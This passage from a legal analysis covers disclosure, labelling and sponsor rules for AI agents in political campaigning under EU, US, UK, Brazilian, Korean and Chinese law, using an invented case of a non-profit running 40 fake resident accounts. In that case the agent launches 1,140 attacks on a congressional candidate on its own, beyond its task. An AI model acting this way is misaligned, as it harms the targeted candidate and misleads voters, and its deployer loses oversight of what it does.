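### Is a reply an interaction or a publication?

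Suppose someone complains on X about traffic, and an agent replies that a new bus line would help. This looks like direct interaction under Article 50(1), because the agent has taken the person's words as input and responded to them in context. That seems true even if the person was talking to their followers and never chose to deal with the agent. The Commission does not require the human to start the exchange, and the rule is meant to protect people who don't know they are talking to a machine.

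Everyone else who reads the thread sees the reply without interacting with the agent. For them the reply is published text on a political subject, so Article 50(4) applies. The test is how many people can access the text, so a public reply that only 12 people see probably still counts. The Commission confirms that several duties can apply to the same system at once. The table applies the Commission's criteria to different kinds of message.

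| What the agent posts | Direct interaction, 50(1) | Published text, 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| A public reply arguing for the bus line | Yes, with the person it answers | Yes |
| A public post that answers nobody | Probably only once someone responds | Yes |
| A public reply consisting of "Well said!" | Yes | Probably not |
| An argument in a small closed group | Yes | No |
| A reply that a person reviews properly and sends | No | Yes, unless someone also holds editorial responsibility |

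Different parties may be liable under Articles 50(1) and 50(4). If the campaign group buys an agent that posts the bus line reply without any notice, the agent's provider may have broken 50(1) and the group may have broken 50(4). One visible label on the reply could satisfy both.

### The code of practice, the delays and the fines

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June. The code covers Articles 50(2) and 50(4) but not the notice required by Article 50(1). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the law. Others have to show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

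Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. The European Commission's examples of deployers include companies with brands to protect, such as Bulgari, Iberdrola and Lufthansa, but no political party or campaign group.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed several of its rules. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the requirements for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay under Article 50 was much shorter, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of generative systems that were already on the market before 2 August. The duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and to label deepfakes and text on matters of public interest, started on time.

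The high-risk rules were postponed partly because member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. The same authorities, known as market surveillance authorities, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, which is more than California's bot law offers.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into very large platforms or search engines. It has power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If a campaign group used an agent that OpenAI had built on its own model, the AI Office would deal with OpenAI and a national authority would deal with the campaign group, even if both cases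 concerned the same reply. A national authority that suspects the provider of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower amount applies. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. A non-profit might not get the lower cap, because EU law defines an enterprise by its economic activity, and campaigning for a referendum may not qualify. An authority would still have to set a proportionate fine, taking into account how serious and deliberate the breach was.

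### The invented case with an EU audience

Suppose that the Californian non-profit runs the same campaign in an EU city, with a local referendum in place of the ballot measure and a candidate for the national parliament in place of the House candidate. Its location outside the EU does not exempt it from the Act, because it directs the posts at people in the EU. If it had campaigned only in California and a few Europeans had happened to read the replies, the Act would probably not apply.

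As deployer, the non-profit has to label the posts, because all 9,000 are public and concern politics. No employee read them, so the exception for human review does not apply. Only replies too short to express an opinion might not need a label. The duty applies to each output and to each person who sees it, so a single announcement on day 1 would not be enough. A label in the names of the 40 accounts would appear beside every reply.

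Whether the non-profit knowingly set out to deceive people about the content is irrelevant here, though that question would probably defeat a case in California. The 1,140 attacks on the candidate need the same label as the 7,860 posts about the referendum, even though the agent began the attacks on its own. A non-profit that had labelled its accounts on day 1 would have covered the attacks without knowing about them.

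Responsibility for the missing notice under Article 50(1) depends on whether the non-profit bought or assembled the agent, which the case does not specify. If it bought a finished agent, the seller should have designed the agent to identify itself. If it assembled the agent itself, it is probably also the provider and has broken both rules.

Avoiding the label through human review would take far longer than the five hours of approvals a day that might have satisfied AB 410, because the EU standard requires someone to check the facts in each reply. If each check took ten minutes, the day's 300 replies would need 50 hours of work, or more than six full-time employees. The non-profit would also be expected to publish its name as the responsible editor.

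An authority might find it hard to collect a fine from an organisation with no assets in Europe. The Act also leaves disclosure of who paid for political content to other rules, including a separate EU regulation that requires political advertisements to name their sponsors.

### Brazil, South Korea and China

Brazil regulates campaigns rather than AI systems. Its Superior Electoral Court judges election disputes and writes detailed election rules. The court's Resolution 23.732, adopted in February 2024, requires anyone who uses synthetic content in election propaganda to disclose this prominently and name the technology. The same duty applies to chatbots and avatars that communicate with voters for a campaign. The resolution also bans any simulated conversation with the candidate or another real person.

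That ban applies even if the conversation is labelled. A chatbot can answer questions as the campaign's labelled assistant, but it cannot pose as the candidate. Some American texting services train bots to sound like a particular candidate, and they would be at serious risk of breaking this rule. Under the 2024 resolution, a candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their registration or their seat. The court revises its rules before each election, so the rules for a given vote may differ from the 2024 version.

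The ban on simulated conversation would not cover the non-profit's 40 invented residents, because they are not real people. But since 2017, Brazil's general election law, Law 9.504 of 1997, has prohibited publishing election content through an account registered with the intention of falsifying the user's identity. This provision fits the invented residents well because it targets the false name, whether a person or a machine writes the posts.

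Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, bans realistic AI-made sound, images and video in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it. Neither rule appears to cover an agent that posts only text.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI products or services to tell users in advance that they use AI. The Act defines a user as someone who receives the product or service. A stranger who gets an unwanted political reply from an AI agent doesn't easily fit that definition, whereas EU law protects anyone the system interacts with.

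South Korea's best-known prosecution of automated opinion rigging used neither law. Around the 2017 presidential election, a blogger known as Druking and his associates used a program called KingCrab to click approval and disapproval buttons on comments under news articles, mainly on the portal Naver, to make chosen comments look more popular than they were. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing the portals' business by interfering with their computer systems, an offence under the Criminal Act. The Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence for Druking in 2020 and, in 2021, a two-year sentence for Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor and ally of President Moon Jae-in, for conspiring with Druking.

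The offence applied because the program sent false signals to the portals' ranking systems. The victims under this offence were the companies, not the readers. An agent that writes its own replies and never clicks a voting button would be harder to prosecute for this offence, although prosecutors could argue that 40 false accounts also interfere with a platform's business.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which have applied since September 2025, place duties on everyone who generates or distributes AI content. A service that generates content must add a hidden label to the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number. Many services must also add a visible label, for example when they generate text that imitates human writing. Users must declare any AI content they publish, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

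The platform must then check the content, which EU law only encourages it to do. If it finds a hidden label, it must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user has declared the content, it must tell them that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The hidden label works poorly for the kind of agent in the invented case, because a short text typed into a reply box carries no file metadata. If the operator declares nothing, the system would depend entirely on the platform's ability to recognise AI writing in a sentence or two.

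## Naming the sponsor of a political message

The duty to name a message's sponsor comes from campaign finance and advertising law. Legislators wrote much of this law for messages that someone pays a broadcaster, newspaper or website to carry. An organisation that posts through its own accounts pays nobody to carry its message, and its main cost is the software that writes the message.

### When US law requires "paid for by"

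The Federal Election Commission's (FEC's) disclaimer rule, which appears online as eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, requires a notice naming the payer on:

- public communications by a political committee (broadly, a group that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year on federal elections), its websites, and any email it sends in more than 500 similar copies
- public communications by anyone that expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate
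- public communications by anyone that ask for contributions
- "electioneering communications", a category limited to broadcast, cable and satellite messages that mention a candidate shortly before an election

Most of the sponsor-naming rules depend on whether a message is a "public communication". eCFR's *Public communication* defines the term to include broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings and telephone banks. Internet messages count only if someone pays to place or promote them on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. Promotion means paying the site or platform to increase the message's circulation, prominence or availability. An ordinary post or reply costs nothing to publish, so it is not a public communication, even if it tells people how to vote or asks them for money.

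The exception for free online posts dates from 2006. The FEC had previously excluded the whole internet from its definition of "public communication", but a federal court ruled in *Shays v. FEC* that it could not. In response, the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) added only paid advertisements on other people's websites. The commission wanted political committees to disclose their online spending "without impeding individual citizens from using the Internet to speak freely". It later extended the definition to apps and advertising platforms, and in 2024 to content that someone pays to promote. Free posts remained exempt, on the assumption that people who post for free are usually citizens giving their own opinions. That assumption does not fit the non-profit in the invented case, which publishes 9,000 free posts under 40 names.

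An independent group that pays to place a message attacking a candidate must include a notice with its full name, its street address, telephone number or website, and a statement that no candidate authorised the message. Readers must be able to see the notice without clicking on anything. If the full notice would fill more than a quarter of a small advertisement, the group can instead give just its name and a symbol or link that leads to the full notice in one step.

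None of the non-profit's posts needs such a notice, because the $6,000 paid for writing the posts, not for circulating them. If the non-profit paid X to boost one of the attacks on the House candidate, that reply would need a notice, but the other 1,139 still would not. Paid subscriptions are a harder case. X gives more prominence to replies from subscribers, so a lawyer could argue that buying subscriptions for all 40 accounts amounts to paying for promotion. But the rule concerns payments to promote "the communication", which fits a boost for one post better than a monthly fee for an account.

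### The separate duty to report spending

Spending on a political message may have to be reported even if the message needs no disclaimer. eCFR's *Scope and Definitions* defines an independent expenditure as spending, not coordinated with any candidate or party, on a communication that expressly urges people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate. Because the definition uses "communication" rather than the narrower "public communication", it does not exclude free internet posts.

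eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* requires any person or organisation that is not a political committee to file quarterly reports on Form 5 once its independent expenditures on one election exceed $250 in a calendar year. The filer must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours and, in the last 20 days before an election, spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. It must state whom it paid, how much, when and for what purpose, and which candidate it supported or opposed. It must also certify, under penalty of perjury, whether it coordinated with a candidate or party.

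Individuals have an exemption for unpaid internet activity, under which neither their time nor their use of computers, software and similar services counts as an expenditure. A citizen who ran an agent against a House candidate from home, unpaid, would have a good argument that the model was software covered by the exemption. The exemption also covers groups of individuals and some small companies that individuals wholly own. An incorporated non-profit has no owners, so it doesn't qualify as such a company, and it would have difficulty arguing that it is just a group of individuals.

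### The $760 spent against the House candidate

Federal law does not cover the non-profit's 7,860 posts on the ballot measure, because the FEC's rules define an election as a contest for federal office. California's campaign finance law governs that spending. The other 1,140 posts urge people to vote against a candidate for Congress, which is clearly express advocacy. The FEC's examples of express advocacy include "vote against Old Hickory".

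The agent writes 60 attacks a day at a daily cost of $40, so spending on them passes the $250 reporting threshold on day 18, a week after the attacks begin. The attacks account for $760 of the bill. On these figures, the non-profit must file a Form 5 with the FEC, although no post needs a disclaimer. Spending on the attacks stays below the $1,000 that would require a 24-hour report.

The non-profit has a good argument that its payment was not a federal expenditure. Federal law treats a payment as an expenditure if someone makes it "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election, but the non-profit paid for a local campaign and nobody there knew about the attacks. That defence would be much weaker if an employee noticed the attacks on day 20 and left the agent running.

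How the cost is divided also affects whether it must be reported. If half the words in each attack were about the ballot measure, the federal share might be $380, which is still reportable. If less than about a third of each post's cost counted, the total would fall below the $250 reporting threshold. An organisation that paid a flat monthly fee for the model could argue that the attacks added nothing to its costs.

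A third objection relies on the 2006 internet exception, which a federal appeals court narrowed in *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC* (Pillard, 2024). The case concerned Correct the Record, a political committee that allegedly spent close to $6 million in coordination with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The committee paid for polls, a 30-person "war room" and a team that answered Clinton's critics online, and argued that all of this went into unpaid internet posts. The court held that the exception does not cover spending that is "only tangentially related" to an eventual post.

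The model's fee is much more closely tied to the post than an opinion poll is, so the non-profit could argue that the fee falls on the exempt side of that line. But the case concerned coordinated spending, where the rules use the narrower term "public communication". The wording on independent expenditures favours reporting. Requiring a report would be a little strange, because the FEC does not make a campaign's allies estimate the cost of free posts that they coordinate with the campaign. Commissioners might well hesitate to pursue an unconnected local group for failing to do so.

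With a larger share of attacks, the non-profit might count as a political committee, which must register and report regularly. Slightly more than 1,500 attacks would take its spending past the $1,000 threshold for that status. But the Supreme Court has limited the status to groups that candidates control or whose major purpose is electing or defeating candidates, and an organisation campaigning for a local measure is neither.

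If the non-profit files the form, the public can learn that it paid an AI company $760 to oppose the candidate. The non-profit does not have to report the text of the posts or the names of the accounts, so a voter who received a reply from one of the invented neighbours could not connect it to the filing.

The filer may also have to name donors. The FEC unanimously found reason to believe that Turning Point Action, a conservative non-profit, had failed to disclose $33,795 in contributions when it reported independent expenditures in 2020, according to the *Statement of Reasons* by Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor. The commissioners voted 6–0 to accept a conciliation agreement, on a staff recommendation dated September 2024, according to the case record, the FEC's *MUR #7892*. The reporting case was fairly simple but took about four years, with a full commission. The non-profit's donors gave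 money for a ballot measure, so it may have no contributions of this kind to disclose.

### The decision not to write AI rules

In July 2023 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to apply the Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. State and Federal Communications' *FEC to Consider Draft Legislative Recommendations* (2024) explains that the ban covers two situations. Nobody may falsely claim to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. Candidates and their employees, agents and controlled organisations may not pretend to act for a rival in a way that damages that rival. "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of a person with authority to act for someone else.

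After receiving more than 2,000 public comments, the commission decided on September 19, 2024 not to begin writing a binding rule. It instead adopted an interpretive rule, which is guidance that does not bind the public. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* reports that under this guidance the ban applies "irrespective of the technology used", but the commission will decide case by case whether a fake video of a candidate is a misrepresentation. Commissioner Dara Lindenbaum considered the answer clear because the statute is "technology neutral".

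The dispute was partly about the commission's authority. Sean Cooksey, its Republican chair, argued that a rule on deepfakes would go beyond what Congress had allowed. The Republican National Committee argued that the ban covers only impersonation. It gave the example of Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign, which had shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious disease chief. The campaign had not claimed to be Trump's, so on this view it had not broken the law. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the statute had limits but thought the commission could have explained what makes a deepfake deceptive and whether a disclaimer would help. Even supporters of a rule conceded that the ban on damaging a rival applies to candidates and their agents but not to independent political action committees.

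These limits exclude almost everything that an AI agent is likely to do for an outside group. The non-profit is neither a candidate nor a candidate's representative, and its invented neighbours do not pretend to speak for a campaign. Even if a candidate ran the same 40 accounts, the ban probably would not apply, because the accounts pose as voters and not as a rival candidate. It would apply if the candidate's AI posed as a volunteer for the opponent and insulted voters. Any agent, including the non-profit's, would risk breaking the law if it asked for donations in a candidate's name without permission.

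### A commission without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation, issue a rule or give a formal advisory opinion. It fell below four members at the end of April 2025, when Allen Dickerson resigned as his term ended. Cooksey had left in January to work for the vice president, and President Trump had removed Weintraub, who disputes that he had the power to do so (Garrett, *Federal Election Commission*, report for Congress, 2025). Trey Trainor left in October, leaving two commissioners, both Democrats. In its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the FEC told a federal court that it could not authorise lawyers to defend it in a lawsuit about its delays.

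Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* (2026) describes the Federal Election Commission as closed and cites a closure notice from October 2025, which probably relates to that autumn's government-wide shutdown. But the commission's chair, Shana Broussard, wrote in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (2026) that staff were still reviewing financial reports, answering questions, accepting complaints and recommending what to do about them. The commission could not resolve enforcement cases or issue rules or advisory opinions. A deployer unsure whether to report an agent's costs therefore could not get a binding answer, and had to either file Form 5 or risk not filing.

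Estimates of the backlog vary, even when they come from the same person. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) cites Broussard's count of at least 195 pending enforcement matters in early March 2026. Public Citizen, also citing her, reported that the number of stalled matters had risen from 154 to 307 in a year. More than 100 new cases in a few weeks is unlikely, so the two figures are probably counts of different things. The higher one is consistent with *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026), which put the December backlog at more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. NOTUS found that the commission had imposed no fines in fiscal year 2026, compared with about $3.6 million in fiscal 2022.

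The commission did not regain its quorum before the midterm elections of November 2026. Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February, but their Senate hearing took place two weeks after the elections (Greenwood, 2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*). A Senate committee approved them on party lines on December 1. The full Senate was due to vote on December 7 (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Their confirmation would bring the commission to four members, two from each party. Since enforcement needs four votes, any enforcement action would then require a unanimous vote.

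The reporting duty stayed in force throughout. Brad Smith, a former Republican chair of the commission, told NOTUS that no decent lawyer would advise a client to break the law because the commission lacked a quorum. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, but under the campaign finance statute these require a knowing and wilful violation involving at least $2,000 in a year, well above the non-profit's $760.

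Private lawsuits are another route. Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC. If it fails to act, the complainant can ask a court to declare the failure unlawful, and if the commission still does not act within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. The House candidate could in principle use this procedure against the non-profit, but would first have to discover that one organisation was behind what looked like 40 people with ordinary names.

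### The EU's rules on political advertising

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 covers far more unpaid material than American law does. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertising, under Article 3, means preparing, placing, promoting, publishing or spreading a message by any means, normally for payment, through in-house activities or as part of a political advertising campaign. The message must also meet one of two tests:

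- It comes from a political actor, such as a party, candidate or campaign organisation, or from someone acting for one, and is not purely private or purely commercial.
- Anyone else publishes it, and it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from local to European.

The regulation can therefore apply even when no one pays a placement fee. Unlike California's bot law, it also covers an agent that presses people to support a bill in parliament. It excludes opinions people express in a personal capacity, and it excludes editorial content unless someone pays specifically for it.

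Each political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and states which election or law it concerns. The label must also disclose whether targeting techniques helped choose the audience. A longer transparency notice, which can be on a linked page, gives contact details, dates, the sums paid and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years.

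The regulation also limits foreign sponsors. In the three months before an election or referendum, companies may sell political advertising services for that vote only to EU citizens, to foreign permanent residents who can vote in it, and to organisations established in the EU and not under foreign control. A Californian non-profit could not hire a European agency to campaign in a local referendum during those months.

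If the non-profit ran its own agent, the rules would be harder to apply. Its 9,000 posts appear to be political advertising, because they are designed to influence a referendum or an election and the non-profit produces them in-house. But most of the duties, including the one to label, fall on businesses that provide political advertising services. A platform that carries a post for free is not one of those businesses. The non-profit is the sponsor and has sold no service. An authority might treat it as the publisher of its own advertisements, but the definitions do not clearly support this. The duties would apply to an agency like LKM, which others pay to run the accounts.

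The rules on targeting may cause the non-profit more trouble. Online political advertisers may use personal data to choose their audience only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with a sponsor label, an agent that searches for people complaining about traffic and writes each of them a tailored reply about a bus line seems to be targeting them with data they never agreed to share for that purpose.

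Fines can reach 6% of the sponsor's or service provider's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. For a non-profit with a budget of €500,000, the maximum would be €30,000, or five times the cost of the campaign at a one-to-one exchange rate with the euro. National authorities set the actual amount.

Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the rules. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the rules took effect, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, citing unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. Politicians and campaigners can still post for free on their services. The withdrawal removes a channel that produced a label and a public record, and it gives campaigns more reason to rely on free posts, which agents can write in bulk.

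### Whether the EU rules reach chatbots

Although the regulation is about advertising, its definition does not exclude chatbots. The phrase "by any means" is broad enough to include a conversation, and whether a message falls under the definition depends on who is behind it and what they designed it to do.

A party's own chatbot that tells voters why they should support the party is spreading a message for a political actor. A supplier that builds and runs the chatbot for a fee appears to be a provider of political advertising services. The label would have to appear in the conversation, next to any notice the AI Act requires. Paid political messages inside a general assistant such as ChatGPT would also count as political advertising, because the payer has designed them to influence votes.

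An assistant's ordinary answers usually fall outside the definition, which covers only messages that are both likely to influence a vote and designed to do so. If a voter asks which party would lower energy bills, a one-sided reply may well influence the vote, but nobody paid for that message and the provider did not design it for that purpose. Applying the definition would require evidence that the provider, or someone paying it, had deliberately tilted the answers. The claim is therefore right about most of what people ask general chatbots, but wrong about chatbots that campaigns deploy.

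### Imprints in the United Kingdom

The UK required imprints on printed election leaflets long before the Elections Act 2022 extended the duty to digital material from November 2023. An imprint gives the name and address of the promoter, meaning whoever causes the material to be published, and of anyone the promoter acts for.

Paid digital advertisements need an imprint if their purpose is to influence support for a party, candidate, elected politician or referendum outcome, whoever pays for them. Unpaid posts need one only if they are about an election, a referendum or a recall petition, and their promoter, or the person they are published for, belongs to a listed group. The list includes registered parties, candidates, holders of elected office, and campaign groups registered with the Electoral Commission, the elections regulator.

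The British rule depends on who is speaking, while the American rule depends on whether anyone paid for placement, so a candidate's unpaid reply on X needs an imprint in Britain but not in the United States. The British Act has no exception for material written by software, so a party that let an agent reply to voters under 40 invented names would have to identify itself in every thread. The imprint belongs in the material itself where that is reasonably practicable. If there is no room, it can go somewhere readers can reach directly, such as the account's profile.

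The rule for unpaid posts doesn't cover small campaigners. A non-party group has to register before it spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning across the UK. If the non-profit ran its $6,000 campaign in Britain without registering, its unpaid posts would need no imprint, including the 1,140 that attack a parliamentary candidate. AI has made it easier to campaign at scale while staying under this threshold. At 67 cents a reply, £10,000 would pay for well over 10,000 posts, more than most small groups could write by hand.

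The Electoral Commission mainly handles enforcement against parties and registered campaigners, while the police handle cases involving candidates. The commission can fine an organisation up to £20,000. In July 2025 the British government proposed raising that limit to £500,000 as part of a wider plan for election reform, and in February 2026 it introduced a Representation of the People Bill to carry out much of the plan. A higher limit would matter to a large party, but it would not affect an unregistered group whose unpaid posts need no imprint.

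## Paid endorsers and artificial personas

American election law mostly bases the duty to name a sponsor on whether someone paid to place the message, while consumer protection law bases it on whether people would trust an endorsement less if they knew who was behind it. The consumer protection test seems well suited to fake neighbours who all praise the same ballot measure, but at the federal level it applies only to commerce.

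### The Endorsement Guides

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies this test to advertising. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, define an endorsement as a promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. Praise for a dog food is an endorsement if the reviewer received it free from the manufacturer as a member of a marketing programme, but not if the reviewer bought it and praised it unprompted.

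Endorsers must disclose a "material connection" to the seller when a significant minority of the audience does not know about or expect it. A connection is material if it might change how much weight people give the endorsement. Payment is the usual example, but a job with the company, a family tie, a free product or the chance of a prize can also count. Viewers expect a film star in a television commercial to be paid, so she need not disclose the fee. They may not expect a doctor who recommends a product on social media to be paid.

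Under the Guides, the disclosure must be hard to miss, easy to understand and, online, unavoidable. A disclosure that appears only on the endorser's profile page or behind a link marked "more" does not meet this standard. The standard is stricter than California's bot law, which may allow a label in the account's biography.

In one example in the Guides, which resembles covert campaigning, an employee of a robot manufacturer praises the company's new product in an online community without mentioning the job. The employee must disclose the job, and the employer should train its staff and monitor any posts that it directed or has reason to know about. The FTC expects advertisers in general to instruct their endorsers, check what they publish and correct violations. A deployer would have to read at least some of its agent's posts to do that checking.

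The Guides set out how the FTC interprets section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. They are not binding, and their stated purpose is to provide a basis for "voluntary compliance". To act against a company that ignores them, the FTC must still show that the practice was deceptive under the Act. A first violation of section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, with civil penalties only if the company later breaches the order.

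In 2019, the FTC alleged that the chief executive of the cosmetics company Sunday Riley had told employees to open three accounts each on Sephora's website under different identities, post five-star reviews and hide their location. The settlement prohibited the company from doing this but required no payment.

### The 2024 rule on fake reviews and followers

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) made some of this conduct punishable from the first offence. It took effect on October 21, 2024, and unlike the Guides, it has the force of law. A business may not create or sell a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or their experience with it. It may not buy reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, and its managers may not review its products without disclosing their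 role.

The rule also prohibits selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes, reposts and comments from bots or from accounts with no real individual behind them. The prohibition applies if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that they were fake. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for notices it sent to ten companies in December 2025, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. Courts can impose penalties for knowing violations, according to FTC staff, and private individuals cannot sue under the rule.

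Enforcement began slowly. DLA Piper (2025) counted one case under the rule by late December 2025, against Growth Cave, a company accused of false claims about earnings. The case closest to involving an AI agent came in April 2026, when the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using bots to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages from profiles that appeared to belong to real people. The case also concerned thousands of employee-written reviews and unproven health claims, so the outcome was only partly due to the bots. The FTC's final order imposed a $4 million judgment and suspended the remainder after the company and its two owners had paid $750,000.

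In May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business with no technicians, and asked for civil penalties over its fake reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* treats the case as a sign that enforcement is increasing.

The FTC has been more lenient with companies that supply the writing software. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews because subscribers could use it to produce false ones. It set that order aside in December 2025. According to Mondaq, the commission concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. Businesses that publish fake reviews are still liable.

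An openly artificial endorser is legal. According to FTC staff, the commission drafted the rule to avoid prohibiting virtual influencers, which are computer-made characters with their own social media accounts. A company's AI avatar may count as giving a testimonial, but the rule forbids it only if the testimonial is false. An "AI" label would disclose that the character is not real, but if the character said of a shampoo, "I wash my hair with it every day", the claim would still be false because the character cannot have used it.

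### Where the commercial rules stop

The Guides define a product as "any product, service, brand, company, or industry", which does not include a candidate or a ballot measure. The FTC could base the 2024 rule only on its power over practices "in or affecting commerce". The rule would bar a company from using the non-profit's 40 invented neighbours to recommend shampoo, but it does not bar the non-profit from using them to recommend a vote. The FTC Act also generally excludes non-profits unless they operate for their own or their members' profit.

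Some accounts both argue about politics and advertise products. Suppose a company runs the campaign instead of the non-profit, and each neighbour also advertises a campaign T-shirt and claims to wear it every day. The shirt is a product and the wearer doesn't exist, so those posts break the 2024 rule. One such post from each of the 40 accounts could cost the company up to $2,123,520 in penalties. The accounts' replies about the ballot measure would remain outside the rule, and the company could avoid the rule altogether by no longer selling shirts.

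A company's financial interest in a vote doesn't by itself make its posts commercial. If a bus manufacturer's invented commuter writes that the company's buses are never late and that people should vote for a new line, the claim about the buses is an endorsement of the company's product. If the commuter only asks for the vote, the Guides probably don't apply, although the manufacturer stands to gain just as much. A regulator could argue that the whole campaign promotes the company, but it would have to address the stronger protection that free speech law gives to political advocacy.

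A candidate who buys 50,000 fake followers to impress voters does not break the rule by buying them, because the purpose is not commercial. The seller might break it, because the rule covers selling fake followers that "can be used" to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose, and the same followers could help the candidate sell a book.

### The Devumi cases

Authorities pursued Devumi before the 2024 rule existed. The company sold followers, likes and views on Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and other platforms, and earned about $15 million between 2015 and 2017. Some of its fake accounts copied the names and photographs of real people. New York's attorney general opened an investigation after The New York Times estimated that Devumi had supplied 200 million fake Twitter followers, according to The Hill's *Company that sold fake social media followers settles with NY state*.

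New York and Florida announced settlements with Devumi on January 30, 2019. The New York attorney general found that the company had violated state laws against deceptive acts, false advertising and criminal impersonation. Devumi neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. It agreed to pay each state $50,000 for the cost of the investigation, according to Proskauer's *In Groundbreaking Settlements, Attorneys General Find Fake Social Media Engagement Illegal* (2019).

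Colorado followed in September 2019 with a consent judgment for another $50,000. Its evidence may have been the firmest, because Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn confirmed the fake activity in response to subpoenas (Colorado Attorney General, *Weiser announces judgment against seller of fake social media activity*, 2019).

In October 2019, the FTC brought its first case challenging the sale of fake indicators of influence. It alleged that Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and had given its customers the means to deceive others. The order banned Devumi and its owner, German Calas, from the business and included a $2.5 million judgment against Calas, of which he had to pay $250,000.

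No court tested the evidence at trial in any of these cases. The four settlements required payments totaling $400,000, less than 3% of the company's revenue.

The New York case is the most useful precedent for political campaigns. According to the attorney general's press release, reproduced in CAN-TECH Law's *New York Attorney General reaches settlement* (2019), the people Devumi deceived included voters, policymakers and journalists trying to judge which people and policies have public support. Devumi was a business selling a service, so consumer law applied to it even where the deception was political. The same reasoning could apply to an agency like LKM, which ran fake accounts for paying clients. Applying it to the clients would require a further argument, because the settlement left open whether Devumi's customers had done anything illegal. When a group runs its own agent, there is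 no such seller for a state to pursue.

### Paid influencers in federal elections

Federal campaign rules give influencers much more freedom than FTC rules do. When the FEC revised its disclaimer rules, it explained that they do not apply when a political committee pays someone to create a message and post it for that person's own followers. A disclaimer is required only if someone also pays the platform to promote the post.

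The FEC first took this position on bloggers in 2006. It agreed with a commenter that campaigns already reported such payments, and that it would be unfair to demand more of bloggers than of other people campaigns paid.

Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to close this gap. The group, which advocates stricter election law, points out that campaigns now usually pay influencers through an agency, so their reports name the agency and not the influencers. For example, the Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly $4 million in payments to Village Marketing Agency without identifying any influencer. Priorities USA, a group supporting Harris, expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post and let influencers decide whether to disclose the payment.

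The petition would extend the definition of a public communication to internet messages "created or promoted for a fee", whoever receives the fee. It relies on the FEC's earlier description of advertising as paying for access to an audience someone else has built, which is what a campaign does when it pays an influencer. The petition reached the FEC in October 2025, when the commission had too few members to act on it.

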